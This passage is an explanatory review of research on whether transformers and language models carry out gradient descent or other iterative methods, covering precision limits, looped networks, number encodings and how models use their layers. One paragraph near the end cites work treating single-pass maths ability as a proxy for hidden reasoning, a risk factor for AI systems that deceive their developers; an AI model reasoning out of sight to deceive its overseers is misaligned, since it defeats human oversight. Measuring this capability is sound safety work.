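To find the cause, Liu and colleagues split gradient descent into three operations: copying entries from one token to another, applying a fixed linear map, and multiplying pairs of entries. They trained small transformers on each. Two layers were enough for an error of 10⁻⁸ on the first two operations, but eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. Adding heads or widening the attention and feed-forward steps helped little. Training a one-layer transformer a thousand times longer reduced its multiplication error by two to three orders of magnitude, so at least part of the difficulty lies in training.

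They then replaced softmax attention with BaseConv, a layer that computes two linear functions of the tokens, one of which mixes information between tokens, and multiplies the results entry by entry. Its output is a polynomial in its inputs, so it can multiply exactly. BaseConv networks with hand-set weights and up to 100 layers ran gradient descent to an error of 10⁻¹³, and rounding errors did not build up noticeably.

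Training did not produce such weights. When Liu and colleagues trained BaseConv networks on the original task, the small ones did as badly as transformers, and the largest had 100 times the error of transformers with the same number of parameters. The plateau therefore can't be due to softmax alone.

The next experiment gave the network an easier task to learn. It had to output the gradient at a given starting point, which is a single step of gradient descent, rather than the solution. The error still stalled, and the researchers traced this to the random choice of training examples. Each training step estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of prompts. Once the error is tiny, the estimates from different batches point in nearly unrelated directions, so further steps don't consistently reduce it.

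Their remedy has two parts:

- They measure how well the estimates from several batches agree. While agreement is high they slowly reduce the learning rate (the size of each training step), and when it is low they raise the rate to get the network moving again.
- They average recent weight updates, which cancels some of the noise. This alone lowered the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

With this recipe, three-layer networks of either BaseConv or linear attention learned to compute the gradient with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹³. Liu and colleagues then ran ordinary gradient descent with the trained networks' outputs in place of the true gradient. This reached an error that the paper gives as 10⁻¹³ in one place and 10⁻¹² in another.

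The researchers specified which step the network should compute, and a conventional program repeated it, so the network learned much less than how to solve least squares. When they trained BaseConv to perform several steps at once, the error rose from 5 × 10⁻¹³ for one step to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for four, and training became unstable beyond four steps. Layer normalization stabilized deeper networks but made the error at least 1,000 times larger.

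Adding both feed-forward steps and layer normalization to BaseConv raised the error on the gradient task by a factor of up to a million. The feed-forward steps can't have ruled out an accurate solution, because setting their output weights to zero would remove them. Normalization could have, since it changes which functions the network can compute. In softmax transformers, inexact multiplication and noisy training both limit precision, and these experiments don't show which one causes the plateau at 10⁻⁸.

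The plateau also appears in problems other than least squares. For a family of simple differential equations, with 25 solved examples in each prompt, Liu and colleagues found no significant improvement between 4 and 24 layers. A 12-layer transformer had an error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻¹⁰ for BaseConv applied repeatedly.

### Zero training loss and failure nearby

A network can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if it computes everything exactly. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that a network of gradient-descent layers with different weights can have zero training loss and still fail after a change in the data that is exponentially small in the number of layers.

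The proof uses as many training matrices as there are layers, and each layer takes the inverse of a different one as its preconditioner. One layer therefore removes the error completely, whichever training matrix appears in the prompt. All but one of the matrices have eigenvalues near the bottom of the permitted range, so the corresponding layers take very long steps. Those steps overshoot on a matrix with larger eigenvalues.

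When prompts have a single input coordinate, the matrix H is just a number, here between 1 and 20. Suppose a 12-layer network trains on eleven values of H spread evenly from 1 to 2, and on H = 20. If a test prompt has H = 10, each of the eleven layers with long steps multiplies the error by 1 − 10/b for some b between 1 and 2, which at least quadruples its size. The twelfth layer halves it. After all twelve layers, the error has grown by a factor of more than two million, and the squared error by more than four trillion. If only one test prompt in four trillion had H = 10, the network's average squared error would match that of a network that always predicts zero.

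The theorem shows that some weights with minimal training loss behave this way, not that all do or that training finds them. In the one-coordinate example, however, zero training loss guarantees the failure. The remaining error is a polynomial of degree 12 in H that equals 1 at zero and vanishes at the 12 training values, and only one such polynomial exists. With more training values than layers, zero loss would be impossible, and minimizing the loss would mean balancing the errors at the different values.

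A looped network has to compromise between values of H in any case, because it uses the same step size a in every loop and multiplies the error by (1 − aH)ᴸ. If a exceeded 2/20, the error at H = 20 would grow with every loop and soon dominate the training loss. For the 12 training values above, the best step size is about 0.093. Each loop then leaves only 7 percent of the error at H = 10, but at H = 1, 31 percent still remains after 12 loops.

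The guarantee that Gatmiry and colleagues prove for looped networks requires that training prompts have large eigenvalues often enough in every direction. It covers the whole range except a strip at the top, which narrows towards a width set by the training data as the number of loops grows. The error bound contains a term that shrinks like a power of 1 − 1/κ, so a badly conditioned class still needs many loops.

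They tested this on 10-dimensional inputs whose covariance was a multiple of the identity. The training prompts used 2, 5 or 9 multiples between 1 and 8, and the test prompts used multiples up to 0.5 away from those. The looped networks were more robust in all three cases, and the difference was largest with two training multiples. Both the theorem and the experiment use linear attention that can do little except gradient descent, so neither covers softmax networks, which have more ways to fit their training data.

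### Looped softmax transformers

In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a looped softmax network, a single GPT-2-style layer applied repeatedly, on the regression task of Garg and colleagues. When trained with 20 loops, it matched a standard 12-layer transformer on prompts like those seen in training, with one twelfth of the parameters. When trained with 12 loops, it had the same effective depth as the standard transformer but did not match its performance.

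To make the loops converge, Yang and colleagues added the original prompt to the layer's input on every pass. Without this, the predictions quickly got worse once the network ran for more loops than in training. The constructions suggest that this is because gradient descent needs the original labels to correct earlier errors. The researchers also trained the network to be accurate after each of the last 15 loops, not just the final one.

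Trained with enough loops, the network settled on a stable but only moderately accurate answer. When the hidden vector had three nonzero entries out of 20 and the prompt held 40 examples, least squares had an error of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, the looped network 0.0006, and the standard transformer 0.0017. On unfamiliar inputs, the looped network did better than the standard one when they varied much more in some directions than in others, and worse when they were all three times as large. Yang and colleagues conclude that the looped network imitates an iterative method only on the input distribution it was trained on.

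### Numbers written as tokens

All these networks receive numbers as entries of vectors. An older line of research represents numbers as tokens, as a language model would, and trains the network to write out the answer. It goes back to *Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021), which rounded all numbers to three significant digits and compared four ways of encoding them as tokens.

| Encoding | Tokens for 3.14 | Tokens per number | Different tokens |
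|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | plus, 3, 1, 4, exponent −2 | 5 | 210 |
| P1000 | plus, 314, exponent −2 | 3 | 1,100 |
| B1999 | 314, exponent −2 | 2 | 2,000 |
| FP15 | 314 with exponent −2 | 1 | 30,000 |

Long encodings break a number into meaningful parts, so the network can learn arithmetic from small tables. Short encodings shorten the sequence but require the network to learn a much larger vocabulary. A 20-by-20 matrix takes about 2,000 tokens in P10 and 400 in FP15.

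Charton used an encoder, which reads the matrix, and a decoder, which writes the answer one token at a time. The best network for inverting 5-by-5 matrices used the FP15 number encoding for its input and P1000 for its output. The product of its answer and the input was within 5 percent of the identity for 90 percent of test matrices, but within 0.5 percent for only 25 percent. The decoder runs again for every token it writes, at least 75 times for such an inverse, so the network performs more sequential steps than it has layers.

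Depth did matter for larger problems. When predicting the eigenvalues of 12-by-12 matrices, decoders with 8, 12 and 24 layers reached 3, 97 and 100 percent accuracy at a tolerance of 5 percent.

In matrix inversion, about 98 percent of the correct answers were for matrices with a condition number below 51.5, and 98 percent of the failures were for matrices above it. Charton attributes this to mathematical limits that affect every numerical algorithm, but the number format explains much of the pattern. Rounding to three digits changes a number by about 0.1 percent on average. Multiplied by a condition number of 50, that becomes a 5 percent error, so even a perfectly computed inverse could fail the test once it was written in this format, and adding layers can't recover the lost digits.

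*What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) supports this reading. One network passed the product test on 89 percent of matrices, but its answer was within 5 percent of the true inverse on 98 percent. Another network, trained to find eigenvalues and eigenvectors, gave a fully correct answer for only 43 percent of 6-by-6 matrices, but its eigenvalues were within 1 percent of the true values in 99.6 percent of cases. For 5-by-5 matrices, nearly all such failures came from eigenvectors that were not quite perpendicular.

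### Five matrix functions

In 2026, Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia extended this approach to the matrix exponential, logarithm, sign, sine and cosine. They used Charton's encodings and a network with eight encoder layers and one decoder layer, and trained it on 30 million random matrices for each function. The table gives the share of test matrices on which the total error was at most 5 or 1 percent of the answer's size. For each function and matrix size, it shows results for the encoding that did best at the 5 percent threshold.

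| Function | 3 × 3, within 5% | 3 × 3, within 1% | 5 × 5, within 5% | 5 × 5, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 99.6% (B1999) | 24.8% | 93.9% (B1999) | 1.8% |
| Logarithm | 93.1% (P10) | 75.0% | 84.3% (B1999) | 13.1% |
| Sign | 97.0% (FP15) | 88.4% | 1.9% (P1000) | 1.9% |
| Sine | 5.1% (P1000) | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Cosine | 10.4% (P1000) | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

No encoding was best for every function. FP15 gave the best result for the sign of 3-by-3 matrices but got no exponentials or logarithms right. B1999 was best for the exponential but reached only 45 percent on the sign. P10 did well on three of the functions for 3-by-3 matrices but on none for 5-by-5 matrices, possibly because its sequences are the longest. Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia have no theory that predicts which encoding suits which function.

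For the sign of 5-by-5 matrices, accuracy is the same at every tolerance from 5 to 0.5 percent. This suggests that the network solves only a trivial special case. If all eigenvalues lie on the same side of zero, the sign is the identity matrix or its negative, and a network that always output one of these would be exactly right on a small share of inputs.

The failure on sine and cosine is harder to explain. Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia suspect that the functions' oscillation causes it. Judging by the constructions, these functions should not be much harder than the exponential, since their power series have the same terms, with some omitted and some signs changed. The error measure may explain part of the difference. If a symmetric matrix has eigenvalues 5 and 1, its exponential has eigenvalues 148 and 2.7, so a network could ignore the second and still be within 2 percent. Its sine has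 eigenvalues −0.96 and 0.84, so ignoring either would produce a large error.

They also trained transformers that took the matrix entries as numbers, passed through sines and cosines of various frequencies. With 2 to 16 layers, these never got more than 0.3 percent of 3-by-3 matrices right. But they had at most 262,144 training examples, less than a hundredth of what the others had, so this isn't a clean comparison of input formats. The results also don't show how accuracy depends on depth, because the main network always had the same number of layers.

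Other recent work has moved back towards explicit algorithms. In *NLAFormer*, Ma, Gao and Ng (2025) construct layers for the basic operations of linear algebra without imitating a general-purpose computer. By their count, multiplying two matrices takes two layers, compared with ten in the looped design of Giannou and colleagues. They combine these operations into a network that learns the conjugate gradient method, and report that training finds update rules that speed up convergence. Their softmax layers use very small scores and rescale the result, so they have the same trade-off between approximation and rounding as similar constructions. This recent work also includes the two studies that recovered rules from trained weights, *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* and the preconditioner of Lutz and colleagues.

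### Noisy and narrow training data

One could reply that greater precision or generality would barely have lowered these networks' loss on their training data. If the labels contain noise with variance 0.01, for example, even a perfect predictor has a squared error of 0.01, and reducing the numerical part of the error from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ improves the loss by one part in a million. On this view, a network could learn an iterative method, but only to the precision that noticeably lowers the loss.

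This may be true of networks trained on noisy prompts, but it doesn't explain the plateau. The least-squares problems of Liu and colleagues had no noise, so the remaining loss of 10⁻⁸ was entirely numerical error that training could in principle have removed. A weaker version of the reply still holds, because they attributed the plateau to the signal from so small a loss being lost in the variation between batches.

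Direct evidence on noise is limited. Charton added noise to the matrices in an experiment on computing eigenvalues. With 5 percent noise, the networks still reached 99 percent accuracy at a 5 percent tolerance. However, the test matrices contained the same noise, so the experiment can't show whether training on noisy matrices makes a network less precise on clean inputs.

The reply is more convincing for failures on unfamiliar inputs. Charton trained networks to find the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices with independent random entries, all on one scale. When the test matrices were 1.2 times as large, accuracy fell from 100 to 7 percent. Training on a wide range of scales raised that accuracy to 97 percent, but accuracy on matrices with only positive eigenvalues stayed at zero. Networks trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues, which are occasionally very large, had at least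 94 percent accuracy on every test set, including the matrices with only positive eigenvalues.

Broader data even made learning faster. Charton's follow-up study found that after 36 million 8-by-8 examples, a network trained on the standard random matrices had learned nothing, even about matrices of that type. After the same number of examples, a network trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues got at least 97 percent right on all seven test distributions. Only 0.4 percent of its training matrices had all eigenvalues positive, so it is unlikely to have handled such matrices by interpolating between memorized examples.

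It is less clear what makes a training set broad enough. For inversion, networks trained on the distribution with the smallest condition numbers generalized about as well as those trained on matrices with a wide range of condition numbers. Charton had expected the wide range to help most, because badly conditioned matrices are the hard cases.

The training data alone don't determine the outcome either. Liu and colleagues trained BaseConv and linear attention on the same one-step task, with nearly the same recipe, and both reached an error of about 10⁻¹³. On larger targets, BaseConv's error grew 10,000 times less than the standard transformer's. Linear attention did almost as badly as the transformer, and its iterations diverged on targets more than four times their usual size. Yet linear attention can express gradient descent exactly, and gradient descent would have converged on all of those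 problems.

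## What the theorems say about large language models

The networks in the constructions work on numbers, and researchers who tested them mostly trained each one for its task. A language model is trained to predict the next token of text, and it develops the ability to learn from examples in the prompt during that training. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether it learns from those examples by gradient descent.

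### The case for implicit gradient descent

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that it does. Their argument starts from a linear layer with weights W₀. In gradient descent, each training input x_i adds a matrix e_i x_iᵀ to the weights, where e_i is the error signal times the step size. After training, the layer's output for a new input x is

W₀x + Σ e_i (x_iᵀx)

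The sum is linear attention with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then read the identity backwards. Without the softmax, attending to the examples in a prompt has the same effect as adding a matrix to a head's weights, namely the sum of each example token's value times its transposed key. They call the values "meta-gradients" and the whole process implicit finetuning. (Finetuning means training a finished model further on new examples.)

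They compared this process with real finetuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. Both methods used the same examples, at most 32, in the same order. Finetuning changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once. When finetuning corrected an answer the original model got wrong, in-context learning also got it right in 86 percent of cases for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. The two methods also moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarities were 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes.

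The overlap in correct answers is weaker evidence than it looks. In-context learning was right on about 76 percent of all test examples, and any two fairly accurate methods would get many of the same examples right, even if they were unrelated. The methods also differed widely in accuracy. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 70.5 percent without examples, 73.9 percent after finetuning and 92.7 percent with the examples in its prompt.

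The identity holds for any values, but attention performs gradient descent on the task only if the values are prediction errors. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues ensures that they are, while Dai and colleagues only draw an analogy between attention and gradient descent.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison of directions and added an untrained network of the same design. This network can't learn from examples, yet its average similarity across five datasets was about 0.09, the same as the trained model's. They also found that the original measure was flawed because it rescaled each vector before taking differences, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. On a corrected measure of changes in attention scores, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one, at 0.22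 against 0.15, so training may produce some real similarity.

They also point out that finetuning a layer uses gradients from the layers above it, whereas in a forward pass a layer receives information only from those below. When they finetuned each layer separately, using a prediction made from that layer's own output, the similarity of directions rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. This objection doesn't affect the constructions for linear regression, because there the gradient belongs to a small linear model that the token vectors represent, not to the network's own weights.

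### Weights, order and behaviour

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent, but doubt that pretrained language models have such weights. If the construction of von Oswald and colleagues were scaled up to the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction's weights also include the factor η/n, where n is the number of examples, and Shen and colleagues ask how a language model's weights could be set to the right n in advance. They also found that the weights of the language model GPT-J kept changing during training while its in-context learning on a news dataset stayed about the same.

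These observations show that language models don't contain the constructed matrices, but a model could compute the same function with different matrices. In linear attention, rotating all token vectors and adjusting the weights to match leaves the computation unchanged and turns sparse matrices into dense ones. Softmax attention also divides by the number of tokens when the scores are small, which would supply the factor 1/n.

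The objection about order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all examples, so their order doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably, more than they did after finetuning with methods that process the examples one at a time.

This rules out exact batch gradient descent, but a network built from gradient steps can also depend on the order of its examples. If each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in a language model, early examples update their residuals without information from later ones. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), the query 3 and η/n = 0.1, two gradient-step layers with this restriction predict 5.70, or 5.64 if the examples are reversed.

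Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with finetuning on four datasets, using one to eight examples. They finetuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the constructions suggest an implicit model might be. In-context learning was generally more accurate than finetuning, and it favoured different tokens. Its ten most likely tokens overlapped less with a finetuned model's than with its own after the examples were reordered. On the news dataset, finetuning reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 percent.

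Shen and colleagues could not test every subset of the weights, so gradient descent on some other internal model remains possible. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

### Context as a change of weights

A more recent result makes the idea of implicit finetuning exact, but at the cost of most of its content. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a feed-forward step whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be its input from attention without the examples, and a + δ its input with them. Then the examples have exactly the same effect on the output as adding this matrix to W:

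Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying it by a gives Wδ, the examples' contribution. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models.

The theorem does not depend on softmax or training, so it also holds for a network with random weights. The matrix depends on the query, so the weight change differs from query to query. As tokens arrive one by one, the matrix changes in steps that Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. However, they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way with a suitable loss. In their experiments, the implicit changes resembled those of real finetuning, but the transformer was trained on linear regression, not text.

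### Looking up labels

The most detailed recent evidence comes from tracing what the attention heads do. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three language models with three to four billion parameters up to twelve sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar". They found that the models store and retrieve the labels in stages:

- About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as positive or negative, into the token of the label that follows it.
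- About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the query sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match.

Gao and Gao tested these steps by copying activations between pairs of prompts that differed in one place. Replacing a sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping its label, lowered the odds of the correct label against the other label about 18-fold. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class made almost no difference. Copying only the attention keys of the label tokens in nine upper layers produced most of the 18-fold drop. When they swapped the labels instead, the change affected the output through the attention values.

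Gao and Gao conclude that no step resembles a gradient update. However, a first gradient step from zero also predicts with a sum of labels weighted by similarity, Σ y_i x_iᵀx_q. The methods differ at the second step, where gradient descent replaces the labels with residuals. The heads they describe retrieve the labels themselves. The heads' method is closer to kernel regression, which softmax attention computes without iterating.

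Other prompts may involve other mechanisms. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites Yin and Steinhardt's finding that larger models learn from a few examples mainly through heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Gao and Gao studied only two-class labelling with short sentences. Neither they nor Dai, Deutch, Shen and their colleagues gave a language model a regression problem, where an iterative method would be most useful.

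### How language models use their layers

Even without gradient descent, a language model could use its depth to build each intermediate result on the last. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by skipping single layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B as it processed ten grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed much more than skipping one in the second half did. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the current token but had hardly any effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute results for reuse.

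The model didn't rely more on later layers for harder problems either. In tests on 20 competition maths problems at each of several difficulty levels, the average position of the layers that influenced later tokens did not rise with difficulty. Nor did it rise with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. The maths result may partly reflect the data, since a written solution already contains the intermediate steps, but this explanation doesn't fit the questions about facts, which have short answers.

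They also trained linear maps to predict the token vectors in Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those in the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the small one. The larger model therefore seems to spread a similar computation over more layers.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these measurements to more Qwen models. One measure of depth use is the point where layers stop erasing features from the token vectors and start strengthening those already there. The table gives this point as a share of all layers for three sets of problems, which range from easy questions about everyday text to problems from a competition for strong high-school students. The last row shows results for a version of the 32B model trained to write long chains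 of reasoning.

| Model | Layers | Everyday text | Grade-school maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 61% | 43% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 67% | 67% | 73% |

The share of layers a model uses changes little with difficulty, and training for long reasoning has no clear effect on it. The exact share depends heavily on the measure. By another measure, the point where the model's provisional prediction gets close to its final one, the 32B model uses about 90 percent or more of its layers. Hu and colleagues describe some of their measures as unstable, so the lack of a trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

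### Loss against layer count

If each layer carried out a step of a convergent method, extra layers would reduce the error exponentially or faster. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how the prediction loss of language models actually depends on depth. They fitted about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, with the formula

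loss = a/m^0.98 + b/L^1.2 + c/D^0.30 + d

where m is the width, L the number of layers, D the amount of training data and d the part of the loss that no model can remove. The formula matched the losses to within 0.4 percent on average. The exponent of L is uncertain by about 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly proportional to 1/L.

Going from 40 to 80 layers therefore divides this part by about 2.3. In linear regression with a condition number of 10, the same increase would divide the squared error of gradient descent with step size 1 by about 4,600, and with Chebyshev steps by more than 10²². (The squared error is the right comparison, because close to the best possible predictions the loss grows with the square of the error.)

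This difference alone doesn't rule out iteration in language models, because the formula describes an average over many kinds of prediction. Suppose the squared error on each kind shrinks like e^(−2rL), with rates r spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each error then falls exponentially with depth, but their average is close to 1/(2L), a power law. The formula also assumes a power law.

The token vectors provide a more direct test of whether the layers perform gradient descent. In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers turned 99.6 percent of token vectors by similar small angles. If the layers were running a converging iteration, the changes would get smaller and smaller. Successive changes were also close to perpendicular, whereas small steps of gradient descent would point in nearly the same direction. This is evidence against plain gradient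 descent as the main use of these layers, though the test could miss an iterative procedure that affects only a small part of each vector.

### Many similar small corrections

Liu and colleagues explain the 1/L dependence by averaging. In their account, each of the L layers estimates the whole correction with some error and contributes 1/L of it. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error is of order 1/√L. The loss depends on the square of the total error, so it is of order 1/L. If the layers instead followed a smooth path in small steps, each would typically add an error of order 1/L². Independent errors of that size would add up to a total of order L^(−3/2), and the loss would fall like 1/L³.

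To test this account, networks without attention, with 6 to 48 layers, were trained to imitate a fixed network with 128 layers. When all layers of the fixed network had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the exponent approached 3 after enough training. When each layer had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the hidden vectors changed much as they do in language models.

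However, the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1 when the correct outputs were sharply peaked, because training was then slow and hadn't finished. Incomplete training could therefore produce the same exponent in language models. Liu and colleagues think averaging is likely but can't rule out other mechanisms.

Gao and Gao's results suggest a different reason for spreading work over many components. A single label-reading head in their circuit already distinguishes the two classes, so the model doesn't need the others to average out noise. But no head adds more than 0.2 to the log-odds, and a typical answer needs about 1.3, so it takes at least seven heads to make the signal strong enough. The circuit also has sequential steps, each shared by many heads, because the heads that write the classes must act before those that read them.

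When Liu and colleagues traced how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", they found one group of layers that retrieves facts about the building and a later group that extracts "Seattle". This finding leaves open the possibility that extra layers would enlarge each group without adding a new step.

Neither account explains why training leads to this arrangement. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, and these did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a model that shares weights between layers, as a looped transformer does, and in models that didn't have to predict the text of the question. The architecture and the training objective may therefore both affect how a model uses its layers.

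### Answers without written steps

Tests that make a model answer immediately show what it can do without writing out its reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, solved 45 percent of a set of fairly easy competition maths problems this way. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) treats such scores as a proxy for how much hidden reasoning an AI system can do in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. He considers this ability a key risk factor for systems that deceive their developers.

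Opus 4.5's score rose to 51 percent when the prompt contained meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, before the answer. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler. Since filler adds no sequential steps, depth can't have been the only limit on some of these problems. Repeating the problem also helped, possibly because tokens in the second copy can draw on the entire problem, while those in the first can draw only on what precedes them.

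The limits on depth apply to a single pass through the network, and language models rarely have to answer in one, since every token they write adds another pass. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, searched models' hidden vectors for signs that the models plan their reasoning before they write it. They found mostly short-range, incremental steps, which suggests that much of the reasoning happens during the writing. This fits the finding of Hu and colleagues that models trained for long reasoning, which gain by making more passes, use their layers much as before.

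A model can also call a program. To invert a badly conditioned matrix, it can pass the entries to a numerical library, which runs as many iterations as the matrix needs, usually in 64-bit arithmetic. The network then only has to write a correct call and copy the numbers accurately, so a lower bound on the layers needed for inversion does not limit the combined system's accuracy.
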